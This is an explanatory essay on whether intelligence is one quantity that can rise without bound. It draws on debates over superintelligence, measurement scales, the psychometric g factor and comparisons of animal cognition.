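# Is intelligence a single quantity that can increase without bound?

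## What would it mean for intelligence to be one quantity without a limit?

Intelligence, in ordinary usage, is the ability to solve problems, learn from experience, reason and plan. People often say that one child is brighter than another, that a chimpanzee is cleverer than a mouse, or that a future machine may be smarter than any human. Such comparisons suggest that every mind can be ranked on a single scale, and talk of machines that keep getting smarter suggests that the scale has no upper limit. Both ideas are disputed. Whether they are true matters to psychologists who give people one test score, to zoologists who compare species, and to anyone trying to predict what very capable machines could do.

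Much of the discussion about machines goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and he expected it to set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better machines. He gave no scale or unit of intelligence. The only number he attached to the machine was an estimate of its value. He suggested a "megakeynes", a million times the economist J. M. Keynes's worth to the world, but was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

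The philosopher Nick Bostrom placed intelligence on a single scale, which Good had not done. In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* he says that most people picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and the physicist Ed Witten at the other. He thinks AI instead starts at zero, passes the mouse and then the chimpanzee, reaches the village idiot only after many years of hard work, and moves beyond Witten moments later. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a similar comparison, in which the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom uses that word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, traces the book's comparison to the AI researcher Eliezer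 Yudkowsky.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked this picture in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). People draw intelligence, he complains, as if it were loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, and then find it easy to imagine turning up the volume. Against this he sets five claims that he calls heresies:

1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
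2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either.
3. Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress, since experiments on cells or particles take their own time however clever the experimenter.

Kelly supports the claim about dimensions by challenging readers to rank eight animals, among them an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a dolphin, from least to most intelligent. He knows of no evidence for such an order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond a human, but it is dim in other ways. Zoologists have many measures for many kinds of cognition, he says, but no measure of the whole. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a quantity can exist before anyone has a way to measure it.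 People could tell hot from cold long before anyone had a thermometer. Kelly partly concedes the point at the end of the essay, where he writes that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal metric.

Readers disagree about the essay. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, calls its five objections "pretty sensible", while Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* cites the essay as an example of arguments that fail to convince. A reader can agree with both, because some of the five claims could be true even if others are false. For example, cost could hold back artificial minds, and experiments could be slow, even if intelligence were one-dimensional, like height.

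### Three questions in one

Bostrom draws a single scale of intelligence. The psychologist Charles Spearman argued in 1904 that a single general factor underlies people's performance on different mental tests. Kelly denies that there is one scale for minds in general, and the economist Robin Hanson takes a similar view. In a passage that Brundage quotes, Hanson treats "intelligence" as just the name for being better at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it.

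**Does intelligence have an upper limit?** Kelly thinks that every dimension has a limit, and asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at it. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, also in Brundage's review, thinks exponentially growing complexity might one day halt AI's progress, and that human intelligence may face the same barrier. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests for AI systems, holds that intelligence has an optimality bound. Bostrom says in the AI Podcast's *Nick Bostrom* that a ceiling at or near human capacity is very unlikely. *Plenty of Room Above Us* supports his view by arguing that human ability reflects accidents such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit but does not find this reassuring. In *Superintelligent* (2016), he compares it to the heat of a supernova,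 which is finite but still far more than a flame-retardant suit can protect against.

Kelly describes belief in an infinite scale as the core of the view he opposes, but Yudkowsky had rejected such a scale in writing a year earlier. They mostly disagree about how far above human intelligence the limit lies.

**Does a score mean anything apart from an environment?** An environment is whatever an agent acts on and gets observations and rewards from. Kelly regards human intelligence as a very specific type that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove the dependence on any one environment by adding up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

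These questions are independent of one another. Chess ratings put all players on one scale, but that scale is defined only for chess. Kelly believes that intelligence has many dimensions, each with a limit. Someone could also believe that it has a single dimension with no limit, or one with a limit just above Einstein's level.

### Better at everything

A scalar is a quantity given by a single number, like mass, so any two things can be compared on it. Bostrom's line is a scalar. Good's definition uses a different kind of comparison, usually called dominance. A dominates B if A is at least as good as B at every task considered and better at one or more.

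Suppose mind A scores 9 for memory and 5 for planning, mind B scores 6 and 4, and mind C scores 3 and 8. A dominates B because it scores higher on both. Neither A nor C ranks above the other, because A remembers better and C plans better. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order. Adding more tasks would not make it possible to rank A and C, because each would still beat the other at something.

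Dominance is enough to give the phrase "smarter than humans" a meaning, which Kelly says it lacks. If intelligence has a thousand dimensions, a machine that beats every human on all of them is clearly smarter than humans, and nobody has to add the dimensions up. Kelly therefore needs the further claim that no such machine will exist. He writes that no one entity will do everything we do better, based on the engineer's rule that you cannot optimise every dimension at once. But this is a prediction about what engineers can build, and it could turn out false even if nobody discovers a single scale of intelligence.

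Taken literally, Good's wording requires a machine to "far surpass" humans even at noughts and crosses, which is impossible because a careful person already plays it perfectly. Yudkowsky fixes this by requiring that, in every cognitive domain, a superintelligence be either better than all humans by a significant margin or at least optimal. Dominance requires only knowing who did better on each task, but "far" and "significant margin" also require some notion of how much better.

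Later definitions also shrink the list of tasks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, quotes a later version in which Bostrom refers to outperforming the best human minds across "many" domains, and reports that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague. Each step makes the definition easier to satisfy but gives up strict dominance. If a machine beats us in most fields and loses in a few, the comparison is like that between A and C above, and calling the machine smarter means deciding that the fields it loses matter little.

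Machines may find it hard to outperform humans in some of those fields. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), which discusses Bostrom's idea, points out that humans compute far more than they can communicate, whereas computers can share their results about as fast as they produce them. If emotional intelligence grew out of this human bottleneck, a machine without the bottleneck might be unable to reproduce the ability. This is speculative, but it is the right kind of objection to a claim of dominance, because the claim is false if the machine does worse than humans on even one task.

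Bostrom is relaxed about this difficulty. When the AI Podcast interviewer asked whether systems such as Google's search engine were already approaching superintelligence, he said the answer depends mostly on what is meant by "intelligence", the scale and "human level", all of which are vague. A search engine is superhuman at retrieving information but cannot do a vast range of other things.

### Order, distance and ratio

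Even where everyone agrees on a ranking, the numbers attached to it may carry more or less information. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. You cannot work out from the finishing positions in a race how many seconds separated the runners. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, which has a different zero, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are also meaningful, and four kilograms is twice as heavy as two.

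Saying that a chimpanzee is smarter than a mouse only ranks them, while saying that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is small is a claim about distance. Bostrom's picture is persuasive mainly because of its claims about distance. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario that clearly assumes such distances can be measured. Computers gain two IQ points a year, matching rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, average humans in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. By 2190 they have an IQ of 340 and are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. At two points a year, this puts Einstein at 200, the village idiot at 60 and the rat at 0, so both gaps are 140 points.

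Squaring every score keeps the order the same, but the gap between the village idiot and Einstein becomes 36,400, and the gap between Einstein and the machine of 2190 becomes 75,600, more than twice as large. Taking square roots instead makes the gaps about 6.4 and 4.3, so the machine is closer to Einstein than the village idiot is. If we know only the ranking, none of these versions is more correct than another.

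Bostrom does have an argument for placing humans close together on the line. In the TED talk he compares Witten with Kanzi, an ape who mastered 200 lexical tokens. He says their brains are basically the same and that only 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor, too few for any very complicated difference to evolve. That is evidence about how far apart they are in design. In the same passage he describes an enormous distance in achievement, from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles. Whether Witten and Kanzi are close together or far apart depends on what the axis measures, which the picture of the line does not specify.

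Ratios of intelligence are even harder to define. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second while a transistor switches at gigahertz rates, a ratio of at least five million. That ratio is meaningful, but it only compares speeds. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of his book, points out that a person running at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of someone's intelligence by ten. Brain size has the same problem. Good joked that whales might be ultraintelligent, citing an estimate that they have about three times as many neurons as humans, while Bengio cites whales and elephants as proof that a bigger brain does not make a superintelligence.

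Kelly also presents it as a finding that AIs are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. But "twice as smart" presupposes a ratio scale, which his first heresy rules out. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress, Kurzweil replied that AI climbs by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly takes this answer as close to a concession. It could equally describe a single process in which the number of levels grows steadily while the resources behind them grow exponentially.

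### Rising for ever, and rising without bound

A quantity can rise forever and still have a limit, because a limit can be a supremum without being a maximum. A maximum is the highest value that something actually reaches. Skill at draughts has a maximum. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved the game by writing a program that always makes the best possible move, so no future mind will play better. A supremum is the smallest number that no value in a set exceeds, whether or not any value reaches it. The terms of the sequence 1 − 1/n, which begins 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, keep rising and get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so the sequence has a supremum of 1 and no maximum.

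Bostrom's book also describes an ideal called the perfect Bayesian agent. It gives every possible world a probability, updates on each observation by Bayes' theorem, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No physical computer could do this. Even a monitor of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, more than all the computations anyone expects to take place in the observable universe. Real machines can only approximate the ideal. Its performance is the supremum of theirs if they can get arbitrarily close to it, but their supremum is lower if physics keeps them some distance away.

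On an ordinal scale, we can remove a ceiling by renumbering the scores without changing their order. If we replace each score x, from 0 up to but not including 1, with x/(1 − x), then 0.5 becomes 1, 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.99 becomes 99. The new score equals 1/(1 − x) − 1, which grows whenever x grows, so every pair of minds keeps its order, but the scores no longer have a ceiling. The series 1 − 1/n, for example, becomes n − 1, which eventually passes any given number. The reverse formula, y/(1 + y), turns an endless scale that starts at 0 into one that stays below 1.

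Gamblers turn a measure with a limit into one without a limit when they convert probabilities into odds. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of solving a problem and another has a 99% chance. The second system's probability of success is a tenth higher, but its odds are eleven times higher, at 99 to 1 against 9 to 1. Its odds can keep growing without limit as its probability rises through the one remaining percentage point.

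Changing the units of an interval or ratio scale cannot stretch a finite range into an infinite one. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by one fixed number and adding another, and converting metres to feet means only multiplying. "Intelligence can increase without bound" is therefore a claim about minds only if the units of intelligence mean something beyond order. Otherwise, it describes how we chose to number the scale.

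Whether a best possible mind exists does not depend on how minds are scored, as long as the scores keep them in the same order. If there is one, it has the highest score on every such scale, and that score is finite. If instead every possible mind has a possible superior, the same ranking can be expressed with scores that stay below a fixed limit or with scores that increase without bound.

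## Do mental abilities rise and fall together in people?

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, a finding that has held up for more than a century. This is the best evidence that the many things we call intelligence might be one quantity.

Charles Spearman discovered the pattern in 1904 using very simple equipment. In *General Intelligence*, he describes interviewing the 24 oldest children of a Berkshire village school, one at a time, in his own house. He played them pairs of notes and asked which was higher, and had them compare shades of grey and small weights. He then compared the results with estimates of their school cleverness and common sense. At a preparatory school, he compared 33 boys' sense of pitch with their examination results. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement, and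 is negative when one falls as the other rises. Across the whole preparatory school, sense of pitch had a correlation of 0.60 with examination results in classics and 0.39 with those in mathematics.

Spearman concluded that one common function lay behind everything he had tested, a much bolder claim than these numbers suggest. In the village school, the average correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination was only 0.38. But his measures were unreliable, since the estimates of intelligence correlated with each other at 0.55 and the three sensory tests at 0.25. He corrected for this by dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, and based his conclusion on the result, which is about 1. With only 24 children, that result is fragile. If the sensory tests had correlated at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the same calculation would have given 0.87.

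Studies have consistently found positive correlations between people's mental abilities. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and use the letter g for the general factor that summarises it. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews the evidence, including the psychologist John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. Carroll found positive correlations and a general factor in all of them, including studies by researchers who had claimed not to find a general factor.

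The correlations vary widely. In the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, which has 29 subtests, they run from 0.046, between remembering words and recognising incomplete pictures, to 0.728, between two tests of mathematics. Carroll arranged abilities in a hierarchy to allow for this, with individual tests at the bottom, broad domains such as memory, reasoning and speed in the middle, and g at the top. Two memory tests correlate more strongly with each other than with a vocabulary test, because they share a domain as well as g.

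Spearman's first theory explained each test score by general ability (g), an ability specific to that test, and error. It had no middle level of abilities shared by some tests but not others. An essay in Cato Unbound (2007) argues that a single dimension failed to explain the correlations even in Spearman's own work. His 1904 paper does contain an exception, in which two Latin exercises had something in common that they did not fully share with two French exercises. He therefore limited his law to activities that were "at all dissimilar".

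### What the general factor measures

Carroll's general factor accounted for about 40% of the differences in people's performance, and sometimes more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a range of 40–60% for the first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor.

Suppose that many people take four tests, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely people differ) of 1. The total variance is then 4. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. All four tests are alike here, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is a quarter of everything in the correlation table, which has four entries of 1 and twelve of 0.5:

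(4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 4 = 2.5

The first component therefore has 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%. The other three components have 0.5 each.

That percentage should be read with care, because each component would account for 25% of the variance even if the four tests had nothing in common. Factor analysis proper counts only the variance that the tests share. Applied to the same table, it gives a general factor with 50% of the variance, so published figures differ partly because they come from different methods.

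Even when the general factor is strong, in most pairs of people neither does better on every test. If we pick two people at random from the four-test example and assume that scores follow the bell curve, there is a 40% chance that one beats the other on all four tests. With eleven such tests, the chance falls to about 17%. We can still give everyone a single score, but in most pairs the person with the lower score did better on at least one test.

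### The same correlations from different causes

At least four mechanisms can produce a positive manifold. An intuitive one is that g is something in the brain, such as its overall speed or efficiency, that every test draws on. If half the variance on each of our four tests came from that one quantity, and the rest from unrelated sources, every pair would correlate at 0.5.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest of them. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), he had realised by 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's interpretation. Thomson imagined that the mind contains a huge number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test calls on a large sample of them. He left open what a bond was. It could be something inherited, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought.

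Suppose there are 1,000 bonds whose strengths vary independently from person to person. Each of our four tests uses 500 of them, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. Any two tests share about 250 bonds, half of what each uses, so they correlate at about 0.5. The table of correlations is the same as before, and the first component again accounts for 62.5% of the variance. Yet all four tests have only about 60 of the 1,000 bonds in common.

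The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary follows explanations more easily, which improves their reasoning, and better reasoning helps them work out what new words mean. In a simple version with four abilities, the final level of each equals its own independent potential plus 0.16 times the sum of the other three final levels. This also gives correlations of 0.5 between every pair, although no general ability existed at the start.

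Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. According to the theory, each test needs some processes specific to its subject, such as handling words or shapes, and some general ones, such as holding information in mind and keeping attention on a goal. Scores on different tests correlate because many tests need the same general processes. The general processes also act as a bottleneck, because a person who loses track halfway through a problem will get it wrong however good their vocabulary is. In this theory, g is a summary of several overlapping processes rather than any one of them.

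### Shalizi's attack and the replies

The statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated Thomson's idea in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He created 1,000 imaginary people with 2,766 completely independent abilities and gave them 11 tests, each of which added up a few hundred of the abilities. Only three abilities were included in every test. Factor analysis still found a single factor that accounted for 47.8% of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for having only one factor. The average over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29%.

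Shalizi argues that whenever the correlations between tests are all positive, a general factor follows from the algebra, whatever caused the correlations. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* reports, citing earlier work, that a general factor also accounts for 40–50% of the variance in personality measures, compared with 41–64% in cognitive ones. Shalizi does not claim to have shown that g, the general factor of intelligence, is unreal. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but is no evidence of what the time is.

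He also claims that psychologists build their tests to correlate, but his critics have the stronger case on this point. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post in defence of g, points out that the designers of the Woodcock-Johnson battery considered g a statistical artefact, yet its subtests all correlate positively. In a study of separated twins and their families, participants took 42 tests from three batteries with different designers, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive.

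The post also cites the three batteries' statistically indistinguishable g factors as evidence against Thomson's theory. This inference is weaker, because if every test samples bonds at random from one pool, tests in different batteries correlate as strongly as tests in the same battery, and the batteries' general factors agree. The finding rules out only a version of the theory in which different batteries draw on largely different pools.

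Brain damage provides a better test of whether abilities correlate because they use the same bonds. Arthur Jensen, the leading modern defender of g, observed that injury can destroy one ability while leaving another intact, even when the two correlate strongly in the population. If they used the same bonds, losing one should damage the other. The post compares the brain to two electric motors running off one battery. Both slow down as the battery runs low, but either can break on its own. Jensen also asked why repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which seem to need many of the same elements, correlate less with each other than vocabulary and arranging blocks do.

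These problems are serious for anyone who takes bonds to be pieces of brain tissue, but less so for Thomson, whose bonds included education and habit. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, sees that flexibility as the theory's weakness. In his view, a bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson had restated Spearman's theory in different terms. But if he is right, general ability is made of many independent pieces, and a thousand such pieces would not behave like one quantity if someone gained or lost a few hundred of them.

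Shalizi concedes that his model fits too well, because its data pass checks for a single factor that data from real intelligence tests fail. He suggests that making the sampling less random might fix this. Deary and colleagues report that a general genetic factor explains an average of 58.4% of the genetic variance across seven cognitive tests, ranging from 9% to 95% for individual tests. They take this as some support for genes that act on general intelligence. But the genetic evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because tests that share bonds would also share whatever genes influence those bonds.

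### Evidence that could separate the theories

Unlike a fixed common cause, mutualism predicts that growth in one ability should lead to later growth in another. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, cite evidence of this between vocabulary and reasoning with visual patterns, in both directions, and between different mathematical skills. However, the blog post cites a meta-analysis in which working-memory training improved the skills people practised but not other abilities. A few weeks of practice may be too short to reproduce effects that build up over childhood, but mutualism would be more convincing if training one ability reliably improved the others.

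Kan and colleagues also compared statistical models of a widely used adult intelligence test. In the standard model, g influences broad abilities, which in turn influence test scores. This tightly limits the pattern of correlations. A looser model, in which g acts on every test directly, fits better in more than 90% of published comparisons. A third model, the network model, has no g, only direct links between abilities, as mutualism suggests. The researchers generated 1,000 artificial datasets from each model and fitted all three models to each dataset. The results for datasets from the network model matched those for real data, but the results for datasets from the looser g model did not.

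This makes a network plausible but doesn't prove that abilities influence one another, because a link in such a model is only a correlation that remains after controlling for the other tests. Process overlap theory could be tested more directly. If it is right, measures of attention and working memory should together account for much of g, and a person who improved at one general process should improve most on tests that rely heavily on it. If g were instead a common cause, an increase in it would raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's dependence on g.

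Twin studies can also test whether genes affect all the tests through one variable, as a common cause requires, or affect each test by separate routes, which would make g a summary. *Evidence that Phenotypic is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) makes this comparison in four large samples and finds support for both the "reflective" view, that g causes the scores, and the "formative" view, that g summarises them. Deary and colleagues judge that the cause of the positive manifold remains a mystery.

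### Separate intelligences

Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, rejected the idea of one general intelligence. In the 1980s he proposed several separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily ones, and the abilities to understand oneself and other people. The idea became popular with teachers, perhaps because it implies that nearly every child is intelligent in some way.

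If "separate" means uncorrelated, the evidence is against him. In Spearman's preparatory-school data, musical talent correlated with classics at 0.63 and with mathematics at 0.51. The blog post describes a British study in which g at age 11 predicted results in all 25 school subjects about five years later, explaining about 59% of the differences in mathematics and 18% in art and design. Other attempts to find independent abilities have also failed. Louis Thurstone claimed to have found seven in 1938, but reanalyses showed that they correlated, and he later accepted that a hierarchy with g at the top might be the best description.

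Gardner's bodily intelligence is harder to judge, because defenders of g tend to say that athletic skill is not intelligence. They may be right, but then whether mental abilities all correlate positively depends partly on which abilities we agree to call mental.

Gardner's claim is better supported if "separate" means that abilities depend on different mechanisms. Brain injuries that remove one ability and spare others are evidence for this, and Jensen relied on the same kind of case when he argued for g. Abilities can correlate across a population and still be separable in an individual. The lengths of people's arms and legs also correlate, yet a person can lose an arm without any effect on their legs.

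### Does g weaken at higher ability?

Spearman suspected that g matters less among more able people, and called this the law of diminishing returns. He compared it to an engine in which adding more coal eventually produces little extra speed. According to process overlap theory, this could happen because weak attention and working memory limit performance on every kind of problem. When they are strong, performance depends more on abilities specific to the task, so a person's scores can vary more from task to task.

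Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that mental tests correlated most strongly in groups with low IQs. The defence of g that answers Shalizi also accepts that abilities are somewhat more distinct in very able people. It notes that specific abilities can add substantially to predictions of achievement in this group, although they add little for most other people.

The effect is easy to exaggerate. Any group chosen for high ability has a narrower range of ability, and that alone weakens correlations. In the four-test example with a single common cause, keeping only the half of the population with the most g reduces each correlation from 0.5 to about 0.27, even though g works as before. Keeping only the bottom half also gives about 0.27, so a fair study must compare groups with a similar spread. J. P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 abilities, found that up to a quarter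 of his correlations were indistinguishable from zero, but he had tested mainly university students. After a later reanalysis corrected for their narrow range and other distortions, all the correlations were positive. Tests that are too easy for the best candidates cause a similar problem, because those candidates get similar scores even when their abilities differ.

So g plausibly weakens somewhat at high ability, but how much is uncertain. If it does, even the human evidence for a single scale is weakest at high ability, which is where people start when they extrapolate to minds far beyond Einstein's.

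### Differences between people

Defenders of g respond well to the charge that it is only a statistical summary by comparing it to height. Height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, yet it is a real dimension on which people differ. A single scale therefore doesn't require a single underlying cause.

But we can measure the height of one person, or of a giraffe, without measuring anyone else, whereas g comes from factor analysis, which needs a population because it works on differences. If everybody had the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no g, although people could be as intelligent as they are now. And if everyone's vocabulary score rose by ten points, every correlation would stay the same. Average test scores did rise over the middle decades of the twentieth century, for reasons that are still unclear. We could not detect such a rise, however large, from the correlations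 within any one generation.

Abilities also don't always move together within one person's life. Deary and colleagues report that vocabulary and general knowledge stay fairly steady from young adulthood into old age, while processing speed, memory and abstract reasoning decline. The declining abilities tend to fall together. People largely keep their rank relative to each other, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and at about 80. The ranking of people can therefore stay stable while some of each person's abilities decline and others don't.

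For the same reason, human g cannot be applied to other kinds of mind. Researchers have to look for general factors separately in AI models and in other species, as *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* does. Among people, skill at arithmetic predicts vocabulary fairly well, perhaps because human brains develop in similar ways and most children go to school. The same relationship does not hold for a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic than any person but has no vocabulary.

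## Can animal species be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Long before anyone tested an animal's intelligence, Aristotle arranged living things on a ladder that later scholars called the scala naturae, with humans above all other animals. Many twentieth-century psychologists kept the ladder and treated fish, rats, cats and monkeys as steps on the way to human intelligence. Bostrom's line from mouse to chimpanzee to human has the same order.

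In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that evolution had produced no such sequence. Living species are the tips of a branching tree, so none of them is an earlier version of another. In his online psychology textbook, Dewey (2007) points out that cats did not descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees. Rats and cats share an ancestor that was neither, and both lineages have kept evolving since. We therefore have no reason to expect a slightly more intelligent rat to think like a cat.

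This rules out the ladder as a history of evolution, but a single scale could still exist. Mice and whales can be compared by weight, for example, although neither descended from the other. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, defends a modified ladder by arguing that evolution can bring improvement and that complexity may be a sign of it. That argument helps only if researchers can measure complexity without assuming in advance that humans have the most.

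The anthropologist Terrence Deacon remarked that nobody would rank dolphins, moles, bats and gibbons by how well they move. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* quotes him and replies that we can still measure an animal's speed or endurance. But ranking animals by speed would give a different order from ranking them by digging, and a single scale of locomotion would be useful only if such rankings mostly agreed. The same is true of intelligence, so researchers have to find out whether species that do well at one mental task also do well at others.

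### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. A fish may learn a task more slowly than a rat because it sees the objects poorly, cares less about the food or finds the response awkward. Macphail argued that until experimenters have ruled out such explanations, they should assume that the two animals are equally intelligent. He made an exception for humans because of language.

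Animal research has many examples of the problem he had in mind. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) reports that chimpanzees seemed poor at judging what others could see when they had to beg food from humans, but did much better when they competed with another chimpanzee for food. In another experiment, macaques beat all three kinds of great ape at learning which object hid a reward. The objects sat in clear plastic bins, and later work showed that such bins distract some species.

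Test conditions can also hide a real difference between species. One review ranked black lemurs level with most monkeys and apes, but the lemurs had five to fifteen times as many trials on each problem.

Macphail's hypothesis is very hard to refute because, whatever difference an experiment finds, someone can suggest another feature of the test that might explain it. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) tried to get around this by comparing animals on many different tasks. Poor eyesight might explain why a species fails at one task, but this is less convincing if the species also fails at tasks that make different demands.

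A weakness shared by every test could still make the results misleading, and nearly all the tests required animals to see well and use their hands. But in many tests the animals only had to uncover a food well, which almost all mastered during practice. Differences appeared later, for example when experimenters made the animals wait longer before choosing. Macaques also see about as well as great apes and still did worse on most tasks. Macphail's hypothesis therefore looks wrong for primates. It is harder to dismiss when comparing a fish with a monkey, because their senses and bodies differ so much that few tests are fair to both.

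### Specialists

Clark's nutcracker, a member of the crow family, and the marsh tit are birds that hide food and can remember more than 100 hiding places several months later, which Bräuer and colleagues say is far beyond what the average human can do. The usual explanation is that birds that live on hidden food will starve if they cannot find it, so natural selection favours the memory they need.

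If that is right, relatives that do not store food should have less need of such a memory. The great tit does not store food, but it raids the stores of birds that do, and it can memorise hiding places by watching marsh tits fill them. This fits the explanation quite well, because the need for such a memory depends on how a species gets its food, and a bird that steals stored food also has to remember where it is.

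Birds with remarkable memories could still fit on a single scale if they also beat their relatives at everything else. Bräuer and colleagues therefore look for animals that excel at some tasks and do badly at others. Dogs understand human communication better than any other species, but they are ordinary at physical problems, and wolves are better at using physical clues to work out where food is hidden. Dogs also cooperate poorly with one another, which suggests that domestication made them better at dealing with humans but not at social life in general.

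New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild. In captivity, though, they do no better than other members of the crow family at dropping stones into water to raise a floating reward, and they solve fewer string-pulling puzzles than ravens and keas (a kind of parrot). Chimpanzees live in complex societies but do worse on tests of impulse control than orangutans, which are semi-solitary. Bräuer and colleagues conclude that there is not "one cognition", and that many skills evolved independently in response to particular needs.

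Humans also do worse than other animals on some tasks. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the player may then switch. Switching wins two times out of three. After many trials of a version of this game, pigeons switched nearly every time, while humans still switched only some of the time. If success at this game counts as intelligence, humans do not dominate pigeons in the strict sense.

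These cases show that the rankings do not agree perfectly, but they are a poor guide to how often the rankings disagree, because Bräuer and colleagues set out to emphasise cases that contradict the idea of linked skills. Some of their evidence is also mixed. In one study, New Caledonian crows did better than carrion crows on physical problems that involved no tools, as we would expect if their skill with tools were part of a broader ability. To find out how much the rankings agree, we need studies that choose tasks without looking for exceptions.

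### Primates from best to worst

Deaner and colleagues searched decades of published experiments on primates and kept those that compared animals of similar age and experience using nearly identical methods. This left 30 procedures of nine kinds. In some, animals had to free food from a bent wire or pull the one string tied to food. Others tested whether they could pick the odd object out of three, or remember after a delay where food was. The animals belonged to 24 genera, or groups of closely related species.

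The researchers then modelled how well each genus did in each procedure as a sum:

performance = general ability + special talent for this kind of problem + chance

General ability is a single number for each genus, the same across all 30 procedures. Special talent can vary with the type of problem, such as string problems or memory problems. If primate genera were specialists, special talents should explain much of the data.

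The researchers found no significant special talents. A simpler model with only general ability and chance correctly identified the winner in 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera (84.7%), and adding special talents did not change that number. Great apes ranked above every other group. The order of the other groups was much less clear, and gibbons and Old World monkeys (the monkeys of Africa and Asia) were practically tied.

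The 84.7% is slightly too high, because the model's 24 ability scores were fitted to the same comparisons that it was then used to predict. The data were also too sparse to reveal most specialists. Only three genera took the sorting test, for instance, and the largest memory test included one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. Baboons came second of twelve in that memory test, but last of ten in a test with strings. Deaner and colleagues expect more data to reveal special talents, though they think the general factor will remain the most important.

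They don't claim to have found a single mechanism behind the factor. Great apes might have several separate abilities that happened to evolve together. They also don't want to bring back the scala naturae, since a lineage can evolve broad abilities without being on its way to becoming human.

In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used published reports of primate behaviour instead of laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of primate research and counted reports of animals inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and took reports of deception from an existing collection. Scientists watch chimpanzees far more than they watch most monkeys, so the researchers corrected for how much had been written about each species.

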